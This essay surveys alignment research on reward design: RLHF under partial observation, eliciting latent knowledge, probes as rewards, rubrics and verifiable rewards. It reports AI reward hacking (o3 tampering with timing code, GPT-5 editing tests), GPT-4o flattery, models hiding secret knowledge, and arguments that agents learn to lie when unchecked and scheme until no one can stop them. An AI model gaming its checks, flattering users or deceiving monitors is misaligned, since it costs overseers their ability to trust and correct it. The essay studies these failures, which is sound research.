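A designer can avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of things an AI has done. An algorithm fits a reward function that predicts their choices, and the AI then trains on it. But people can judge only what they see, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when they see only part of what the AI did.

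In one model of learning from human feedback, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges each option by its expected value under that belief. The usual algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns how good the AI's behavior looks to the evaluator, and training favors the behavior that looks best.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In "deceptive inflation," the AI's behavior looks better than the truly best behavior would, and the evaluator overestimates it by more than they would overestimate the best behavior. "Deceptive" doesn't imply that the AI intends anything. For example, a robot looking after a child might loop an old recording on the screen. In "overjustification," the evaluator underestimates the AI's behavior by less than they would underestimate the best behavior, but the AI achieves this by doing worse. The robot might,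 for instance, wake the child every hour to wave at the camera.

They prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, without random noise, then an AI trained to look best must do at least one of these things whenever looking best and being best conflict. The proof is short. Over many episodes,

how good it looks − how good it is = overestimation − underestimation.

The trained AI's behavior looks better than the best behavior but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value is higher. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must have risen, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimation must have fallen, which is called overjustification.

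In two examples, an AI installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. In the first, the AI can discard error messages, so an empty log may mean that it skipped an installation or that it hid a failure. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough teaches it to hide failures. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the AI can print a long report that the evaluator would prefer not to read. An evaluator who is too suspicious of silence teaches it to print the report. Telling evaluators to be more skeptical can therefore stop the AI from hiding failures but teach it to print unwanted reports.

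### Two rewards with the same average

Suppose the engineer knows exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, and corrects for it. The feedback may still not contain enough information. Say that a parent who sees a calm picture believes, correctly, that there is a 0.8 chance of a safe child on a live feed and a 0.2 chance of a looped picture. Here are two reward functions the parent might have:

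| | Safe child | Looped picture | Average for a calm picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Reward B | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 |

Suppose an alarming picture is worth 0 under both reward functions, A and B. With β = 1, a parent with either one chooses the calm picture over the alarming one σ(0.8) ≈ 69% of the time. No number of these comparisons can distinguish A from B, even though A ranks the safe child above the looped picture and B ranks the looped picture above the safe child.

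The difference affects which action earns a robot more reward. If the robot tends the child, it has a 0.9 chance of keeping the child safe. Under A, tending the child earns an expected reward of 0.9 and looping the picture earns 0. Under B, tending earns 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and looping earns 1. There is also no limit to how much more a looped picture could earn than a safe child, since rewards of −24 for a safe child and 100 for a looped picture give the same average of 0.8.

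Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the "ambiguity." It consists of all the ways to change the total rewards of possible episodes without changing the evaluator's average for any observation. Their example with hidden errors has this problem, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was discarding errors. The example with long reports has no ambiguity, so a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can recover the right values.

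More varied observations can remove the ambiguity. Suppose some pictures include a clock showing the right time, and the parent is 99% sure that those are live. Reward A then gives these pictures an average of 0.99, while B gives them about 0.75. The two equations

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8 and 0.99x + 0.01y = 0.99

have only one solution, which is x = 1 for a safe child and y = 0 for a looped picture. The clock helps because it changes what the parent believes. More pictures without clocks would not.

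A learner that knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs learned the best behavior in three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed to. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity about the evaluator's values remained. They also prove that when there is no such ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

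### Modeling what the evaluator believed

No one could write down an evaluator's probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing beliefs with a limited number of features, such as "the child is safe." They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. Given the evaluators' beliefs, a learner could attribute the feedback to grasping the ball rather than hovering near it.

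In their model, each feature f has a weight r_f, which is how much the evaluator likes it. The true value of an episode and the evaluator's score for it are

true value = Σ (how much f was present) × r_f,

score = Σ (how much the evaluator believes f was present) × r_f.

The learner uses the scores to solve for the weights, then applies those weights to what really happened. This works fully if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations, as they did once some pictures included a clock.

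To use this method, the designer needs to know which features the evaluator uses and what the evaluator will believe after each observation. The designer also needs a way to measure how much of each feature was really present. For the robot, this means telling whether the child was really safe, which the engineer couldn't specify to begin with.

Lang and Forré partly relax these requirements. They prove that the designer can use a different set of features if the new set can represent every combination of values and feedback that the evaluator's own features allow, and if the evaluator's beliefs still vary enough to determine the weights. They propose looking for such a set inside large pretrained AI models, which may have learned features rich enough to translate into human ones. Their paper is theoretical, and they don't test this proposal.

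### Reward signals or considered preferences?

Even a perfect learner would need to know which of a person's attitudes to learn. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, observes that people have various kinds of desires and preferences, and also reward functions if their brains use reinforcement learning. On Butlin's account, an AI built to serve the public would have to learn one of these, or some mixture, before it could combine many people's values.

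De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning, despite its name, doesn't recover the brain's reward function. People choose according to the total value they expect from an outcome, including everything it may lead to. For example, Miriam chooses the flu shot even though the needle may well produce a negative reward signal. Her choice reveals her preference but not the reward signals that helped form it.

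If reward signals are evidence about what people value, a machine can learn from them without trying to increase them, much as a doctor uses a thermometer. There is some case for targeting the signals themselves, because preferences can depend on mistakes, as when someone wants to smoke only because they believe it is harmless, and reward signals might seem a more solid foundation. But a machine that aimed to raise those signals would wirehead the worried parent by giving them a pill or a forged insurance policy.

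This leaves considered preferences, roughly what a person would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. They are the better target but harder to observe, because most people haven't gone through that process. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help the mistaken smoker to smoke. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and does not treat preferences as basic at all.

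### Learning values by name

Another approach starts with a list of values that people already have words for. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), the machine first learns what each value means in a particular setting, from experts who compare options on that value alone. It then infers from an individual's choices how much weight that person gives to each value.

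Their running example is a driver choosing between two routes. The researchers simply assume a score for each route on each value, based on travel time for efficiency and on fuel consumption for sustainability. Both are costs, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total for a driver who weights efficiency double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City center | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
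| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

A driver who cares more about efficiency than sustainability may still take a less efficient route if it saves enough fuel. A learner that saw only this choice might conclude that the driver puts sustainability first. If the learner knows what both values mean, it can consider weights for them that also fit the driver's other trips.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters, who balanced professionalism against saving as many lives as possible, and on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network. When they used the learned meanings to compare pairs of action sequences, the results matched the true ones over 98% of the time for the firefighters and 100% for the drivers. For the firefighters, the method also recovered the weights almost exactly.

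These conditions favored the algorithm. The simulated agents chose by adding up weighted values, as the algorithm assumed, and the drivers' values were simple functions of numbers it received as input. The algorithm also learned the weights from the agents' complete decision rules, whereas a real application would have only a sample of choices. The results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not how well those assumptions fit people.

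The most important assumption for the question of concepts is that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that this can fail for fairness, which may mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of the work. Suppose someone who cares a great deal about fairness refuses to do half of a job because she did all of the last one. A machine that had learned fairness as an equal division of the work would infer that she doesn't care much about fairness.

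## Do learned models contain the concepts people value, and can a reward be attached to them?

Teaching a machine each value by name is slow, and it goes wrong when people mean different things by the same name. It would be easier if a machine that had learned to predict the world already had a variable for whether the child is safe. An engineer could then look for that variable and reward the machine when it indicates that the child is safe.

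Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hard to explain unless they had already picked out roughly the things that adults have words for. If different minds tend to form the same concepts, a machine may form them too.

### Concepts that other minds can recover

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one mind can be sure that another mind's model contains its concept. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

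- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas that has settled in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. You can measure it in any small region, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in a distant one.

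For a smaller example, suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches. The coin's identity satisfies mediation exactly. With one flip per batch, it fails redundancy, because a single flip points to the wrong coin 10% of the time. With eleven flips per batch, the majority points to the wrong coin only about 3 times in 10,000, so the coin's identity is very nearly a natural latent.

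The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant. The proof has two halves:

1. If Λ is redundant, X₁ and X₂ both carry it. Anything they share has to pass through Bob's latent, so his latent determines Λ.
2. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂ itself, since each satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's guarantee has to cover these cases, so she must be able to recover Λ from either part alone.

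The result also tolerates small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Seeing the second batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first was mostly heads. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave her with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

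This guarantees that the information is in Bob's model, but not that he has a convenient variable for it. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for the stronger claim. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything two parts of the world have in common, so a system with limited capacity will often find it useful.

Some concepts also fit the conditions much better than others. "The child is alive" is a good candidate because pulse, breathing and warmth each reveal it. "The child is safe" is a worse one because it depends partly on future events, and most of the room may contain no evidence of it.

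The paper makes no claim about human values. Wentworth has argued elsewhere that the inputs to human values are mostly natural abstractions, his broader term for concepts that many kinds of minds would find useful. He doesn't claim that the values themselves are natural abstractions.

### Do networks agree with one another?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that separately trained neural networks learn similar representations. Much of the discussion goes back to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality.

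They compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they listed the ten images the vision model placed nearest to it. For its caption, they listed the ten captions the language model placed nearest. The score is the share of the ten images whose captions are on the second list, and chance would give about 0.01.

Better language models scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement. Their mathematical argument for convergence assumes that images and text each preserve all the information about the underlying events. They admit that this often fails, and ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech," an idea no more abstract than many of the things people value.

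Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large models can look similar by accident. Wider ones have more dimensions in which to agree by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To measure this effect, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and found a score τ that only about 5% of shuffled pairings exceeded. They then rescaled the real score s as

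calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if s was below τ. For a common measure of how well the overall layouts match, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest neighbors it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close together, but they find little evidence of convergence on the whole map.

That conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating the best match over many layers can remove a global trend, so the trend's disappearance isn't conclusive. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relationships between items converge at both scales after calibration, but the trend weakens as the test requires closer agreement on exact distances.

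A more basic problem is that 1,024 images are too few to test fine distinctions. If the collection has only a few cars, those will be a car's nearest neighbors in both a vision model and a language model. With millions of images, the nearest neighbor in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead, agreement between vision and language models held steady. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

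Koepke and colleagues also report that, among recent language models, those that do better on reasoning tests no longer agree more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement and performance on a test of general knowledge was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions. It was still 0.59 when Herbst and colleagues cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. But they used 1,024 images at a time, so their result doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

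Broad agreement is enough to find a concept like "child" or "dog," but it may not be enough to distinguish a sleeping child from one overcome by gas, since the two would look almost the same in a picture.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that measures of similarity can't determine what a representation is about. If something in an animal's brain responds to cows and also to horses on dark nights, it could represent "cow," with occasional mistakes, or "cow or horse on a dark night," with none. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding between these the disjunction problem. It also arises for a variable that is high both for safe children and for looped pictures. Even if two networks had perfectly matching variables of this kind, the match wouldn't show whether they represent "safe children" or "safe children or looped pictures."

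### Do human-like representations help with human values?

People's judgments of similarity provide a more direct test. For *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." People judged how similar the actions were and rated each one from 0 to 100 on ten values.

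A simple learning program started with only a set of similarities between the actions, taken from a language model. It spent 1,000 steps choosing among 25 of the actions, with people's ratings as rewards, and then chose among the other 25 without feedback. For five of the values, the table gives the correlation between how human-like the similarities were and how well the program did. A "bad" action is one rated below 50.

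| Value | Average rating while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average rating on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Human-like similarities helped with new actions for nine of the ten values, all except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty was an exception because people differ too much in what they find difficult. The evidence that human-like similarities also make learning itself safer is weaker. For four values, including morality, programs with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions while learning.

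A control experiment shows a much larger effect. While learning morality, the program took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 steps when it used people's similarity judgments, and 594 when "similar" meant only that two descriptions were about the same length. So a learner needs a representation in which morally similar actions are near each other, but differences between language models have a less consistent effect.

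Each action in this study fit into one line of text, and the raters saw everything the program was judged on. An engineer also needs the model's concept to be right when the people giving feedback can't see what happened.

### The missing diamond

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described that problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens, so the people watching still see a diamond. The AI's model may represent the theft, since it has to track what the thief does to predict the camera's image.

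They want to train a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can supply answers only for cases they think they understand, and at least two reporters fit those answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes both under their original names. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence.

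The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly. Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them. If a hidden theft fooled people in 1% of the cases, the direct translator would match 99% of their answers and the human simulator would match all of them.

A preference for simple reporters might not help either. The direct translator has to convert the AI's ontology into ours, so it may have to grow as the AI's model becomes more complicated, while the human simulator needs only a model of a person. Christiano and his coauthors considered several remedies and, for each one, described a case in which it would fail. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, though, so a remedy they rejected could still work in practice.

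### Reading what a model knows

Experiments since then give some grounds for optimism. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern inside language models that behaves as truth should. If p(x) is the probability read from the model's activity for a statement and p(not x) is the one for its negation, they minimized

(p(x) + p(not x) − 1)² + min(p(x), p(not x))².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages assigning every statement a probability of one half. The method needs no human labels. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites it as evidence that models encode truth internally even when their outputs are unreliable. But "a well-informed person would believe x" satisfies the formula about as well as "x is true," so the formula alone can't rule out a human simulator.

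*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes how Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, for example whenever the name Bob appeared. Their probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, could often recover the correct answer from the middle layers, whatever the model output. This is fairly good evidence that a model can represent a fact and report something else.

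However, reading a model's internals isn't always the best way to find out what it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. In every setting, the most effective method they tried involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to its internal activity.

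Other researchers train a second model to interpret the first one's activity, and *Split Personality Training* trains an alternative persona inside the model to report information the main persona has. Both are reporters, so they could also learn to report what people would believe.

In the experiments with quirky and secretive models, the researchers knew the right answers because they had chosen the errors and secrets themselves. This let them measure the results, but it also makes the results weak evidence about cases no one can check. A closer test would stage thefts that fool the people who label the training data but not the people who run the experiment. If a reporter trained on those labelers' mistaken labels still reported the thefts, it would be acting as a direct translator in at least those cases.

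### Attaching a reward to a concept

Kaj Sotala proposed a version of the engineer's plan in *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI* (2015). No one can formally define a concept like well-being, but Sotala reviewed evidence that human brains form concepts using a fairly limited set of mechanisms. A machine that used similar mechanisms might form similar concepts, and its designers could then refer to those concepts without defining them. He recognized that human concepts also depend on our bodies and social lives, which a machine wouldn't share.

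A modern engineer could try this with a probe. If h is the list of numbers that describes a network's internal activity, the engineer collects examples of safe and unsafe children, fits weights w and a constant b, and sets

reward = σ(w · h + b),

which is near 1 when the activity resembles the safe examples. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several recent attempts to draw reward signals from a language model's internal representations, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes such features as supervision for open-ended tasks. These are the tasks where the approach would help most, since no simple program can check the answers.

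A probe can also help training without supplying the reward. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a probe predicts how much reward a separate checking program will give, and training uses the actual reward minus the prediction. If the probe predicts 0.8 on some problem, a correct answer counts as +0.2 and a wrong one as −0.8. As long as the prediction doesn't depend on the particular answer being scored, errors in it make learning noisier but don't change which answers training favors on average. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for fooling this probe, as it would if the probe supplied the reward.

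### What optimization does to the probe

Suppose a probe for the child's safety is right about 99.9% of the robot's possible plans. The other 0.1% leave the child in danger but get a perfect score, slightly above the best honest plan. A robot that considers n plans and takes the highest-scoring one picks a bad plan whenever its list contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a bad plan |
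|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The probe is equally accurate in every row, so its accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how it will perform as a reward. The robot searches for the plans that score best, and these include the probe's worst errors. Training can have the same effect without explicit planning, because it strengthens whatever scored well.

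If the probe reads the same network that the engineer is training, training can go wrong in a second way. Suppose two numbers inside the network, h₁ and h₂, always rose and fell together in the engineer's examples. The probe reads their average, but the robot's actions depend only on h₁. Training could then raise h₂ alone, which would increase the reward without changing the robot's behavior. This is like the pill that makes a parent confident the child is fine.

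How easily this happens depends on the training method. If the engineer adjusts the network by following the probe's gradient, training pushes directly on h₂. Policy gradient methods push on it less directly, but a language model could still learn to write reassuring sentences to itself if they raised the probe's reading.

The engineer can block the second route by attaching the probe to a frozen copy of the network, which training never changes. The robot can then affect the reading only through the copy's input. If that input includes the robot's own actions, the copy may be able to detect that the picture is a loop.

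Even then, the result depends on which concept the probe found. A reward based on "the child is safe" would favor tending the child, while one based on "a person watching would think the child is safe" would favor looping the picture. If all the engineer's examples came from nights when no one had touched the screen, probes for the two concepts would have given the same reading on every example.

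## What are AI systems rewarded for in practice?

Almost all the rewards in use depend on what a model visibly does. They come from a measured result, people's ratings, or written criteria that a second model applies. Few developers use a probe of the model's internal activity as the reward.

### Passed tests

For math and programming, a program can often check the answer. It outputs 1 if the answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned largely this way:

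1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward r.
3. Training compares each reward with the group's average and makes the better answers more likely.

The strength of the push on each answer is

A = (r − average) / standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer then gets a weight of +1.73 in the training update, and each failing one gets −0.58.

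This kind of reward is about a signal. A passed test is an observation, and whether the program works is a latent variable that the test gives evidence about. In math, a correct final answer is strong evidence that the model solved the problem, though it can still reach the right number through faulty steps. Passing tests is weaker evidence that a program works, because a model that can edit the tests can pass them without solving the problem.

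### Ratings

When no program can check an answer, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the AI with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. Raters can judge only what they see, so the AI's reward depends on what they believe about its answers.

An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o showed how much the choice of rating matters. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said the new reward had probably weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users usually rate advice before trying it, so their clicks reflect how good the advice sounds.

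### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of written criteria for a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model with rubrics for questions in medicine and science. A stronger model used each question and a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The small model then wrote 16 answers to each question, and a judge model, GPT-4o mini, scored them against the rubric.

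In one version, the judge marks each criterion j as met (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and

reward = Σ w_j × c_j / Σ w_j.

The weights w are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. An answer that omits this but meets the other three criteria still earns 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66. In the other version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues describe the fixed weights as sometimes brittle.

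A rubric rewards a concept expressed in words, at least if the judge applies those words well. But Gunjal and colleagues want a judge to be able to check each criterion without outside context or expert knowledge. For a robot that looks after a child, that rule would favor the criterion "the robot reports that it checked the window" over "the child is safe."

Developers can also give the judge general principles, as Anthropic does with the document it calls a constitution. In the rubric experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response contains correct information," worked worse than criteria written for each question.

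### Do words help?

Gunjal and colleagues tested several rewards on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers with rubrics written by doctors. Four of their results separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of a reference answer:

| | Judge gives a score without a rubric | Judge gives a score with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
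| Reference answer available | 31.7% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. Some of that gain may come from the knowledge of the model that wrote the rubrics, which was stronger than the judge. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly beats a judge with a reference answer, but the two are nearly tied, at 32.0% and 31.7%.

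GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would also have scored well on the test. The results on GPQA-Diamond are more convincing because its multiple-choice science questions have an answer key. Rubric training beat training on a judge's rubric-free scores by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench.

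None of these comparisons included a reward model fitted to people's choices or a reward for correct final answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study that rewarded correct final answers on questions with definite answers and used rubrics for open-ended ones. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

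Rubrics can still depend on preferences. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric and another uses it to predict which of two answers is marked as better in the preference data. Both train on whether the prediction is right. Suppose people preferred software logs with no error messages, without knowing that the AI was hiding the errors. The best rubric for predicting their choices might include the criterion "the log shows no errors."

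Writing the reward in words moves much of the problem to the judge. This is still an improvement when the judge can see what the AI is doing. A judge that knows the goal is "help this person get fit" can reject a plan to shake the person's step counter, even if no one thought to forbid it, but not if it sees only the step count. Even a judge that sees everything makes mistakes, and training reinforces answers that exploit them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that scoring each answer separately leaves rubric rewards open to this kind of gaming, and proposes comparing answers in pairs under an explicit set of rules.

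### How often models game the score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks but in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to speed up a program and instead interfered with the code that timed it.

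*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes real programming problems and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by putting the tests ahead of the instructions. In the version that changes one test per problem, GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems from large software projects. Some of those passes may reflect confusion about whether to trust the tests or the instructions, but in many the model cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing code to recognize them.

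Both studies used models from 2025 and tasks that made gaming unusually easy or visible, so neither percentage shows how often models do this in ordinary use. METR reported in August 2026 that the AI agents behind a July security incident seemed driven mainly by learning how their scorer worked.

### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton raise a different objection to ratings in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that raters usually judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that is better than its raters realize, because they will mark the strategy down.

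One proposal is to use "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. For a cake recipe, that means asking someone who ate the cake instead of an expert who read the instructions. Such a reward can also correct gaps in people's concepts. A parent who had never heard of carbon monoxide would give good ratings to a robot that sealed every window, but a reward based on the child's blood oxygen could reveal the danger.

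A general-purpose assistant can't pursue one measurement for everyone, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness," a simple version might be

reward = w₁ × heart health + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × steps.

The agent learns to maximize this reward, while the weights gradually change in response to the user's satisfaction. If people were unhappy with what the agent was doing, the system would change what it measured, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

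The agent would be pursuing signals that depend on the user's beliefs about how things are going. This works quite well for a cake, because people can report whether they enjoyed it, but less well for the child, because a parent downstairs may be satisfied by a recording.

Silver and Sutton say that this approach does not guarantee perfect alignment and that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. Silver is now pursuing the broader idea at his startup, Ineffable Intelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors value the company at $5 billion and that it hopes to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. *The Father of Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, 2026) reports that Sutton argued in July that today's language models lack goals because they have no reward signal.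 His argument applies to models trained only to predict text, but not to the reward-trained models in this section.

### The paint shaker

Steven Byrnes agrees that future AI may learn mostly from experience but thinks this proposal would produce dangerous agents. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he imagines an agent rewarded for the steps on a user's fitness tracker, which it could increase by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the system shifted weight from steps to sleep, the agent could drug the user. If the system rewarded expressions of satisfaction, the agent could force the user to say they were satisfied.

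Byrnes sees little point in adjusting the weights on different measurements if every combination rewards something terrible. Today, developers who find an agent doing the wrong thing can turn it off, change the reward and train it again. He expects this to keep working, and to keep making money, until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent could behave well until no one could stop it.

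A commenter replies that human feedback would fix these examples, because an agent still in training can't force anyone to approve of it. Its early attempts to do so would earn bad feedback, and it would learn not to value them. Byrnes answers that a capable agent learns exceptions, just as a chess program learns that losing its queen is usually bad but also learns when to sacrifice it.

The reply is stronger than that answer suggests, as Byrnes's own example of addictive drugs shows. Many people refuse such drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking them would produce a large reward signal. An agent that already cared about its user's fitness might refuse the paint shaker for the same reason. Byrnes accepts that a flawed reward and an agent's imperfect learning could cancel out like this, but he thinks it unlikely and notes that Silver and Sutton give no reason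 to expect it. Their disagreement therefore depends heavily on what an agent cares about when it first becomes able to cheat without being stopped, which the proposal leaves to chance.

Another commenter suggests, on Silver's behalf, that researchers will have time to improve the method before agents become dangerous. This hope is reasonable if failures are visible, but less reassuring if a capable agent hides them, because developers would then see what looks like steady improvement.

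### Lying and getting caught lying

Byrnes followed this criticism with a broader one in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest covers how to maximize it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can completely change what an agent learns. For example, if programmers swapped the rewards for winning and losing a board game, the same algorithm would become skilled at losing.

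He compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same reward function, even though the first sounds much better, because only detected lies can be penalized.

Suppose a successful lie raises an agent's score by 0.2, a detected lie lowers it by 1, and a checker reads 30% of the agent's conversations closely enough to detect any lie. An agent that can't tell which conversations the checker will read gains 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 per lie on average but loses 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, a net loss of 0.16, so the penalty trains it to be honest. An agent that can tell lies only in the 70% that the checker won't read. It still gains an average of 0.14 per conversation and avoids the loss, so the penalty trains it to notice when it is being checked.

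In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions or the state of the world. He includes both outcome and rating rewards, and rubrics also qualify when the judge reads only the answer. He predicts that powerful agents trained on such rewards will learn to break rules whenever they expect to get away with it. He argues that catching them more often won't remove the motive, just as punishing a prisoner's failed escapes wouldn't make him stay if the guards disappeared.

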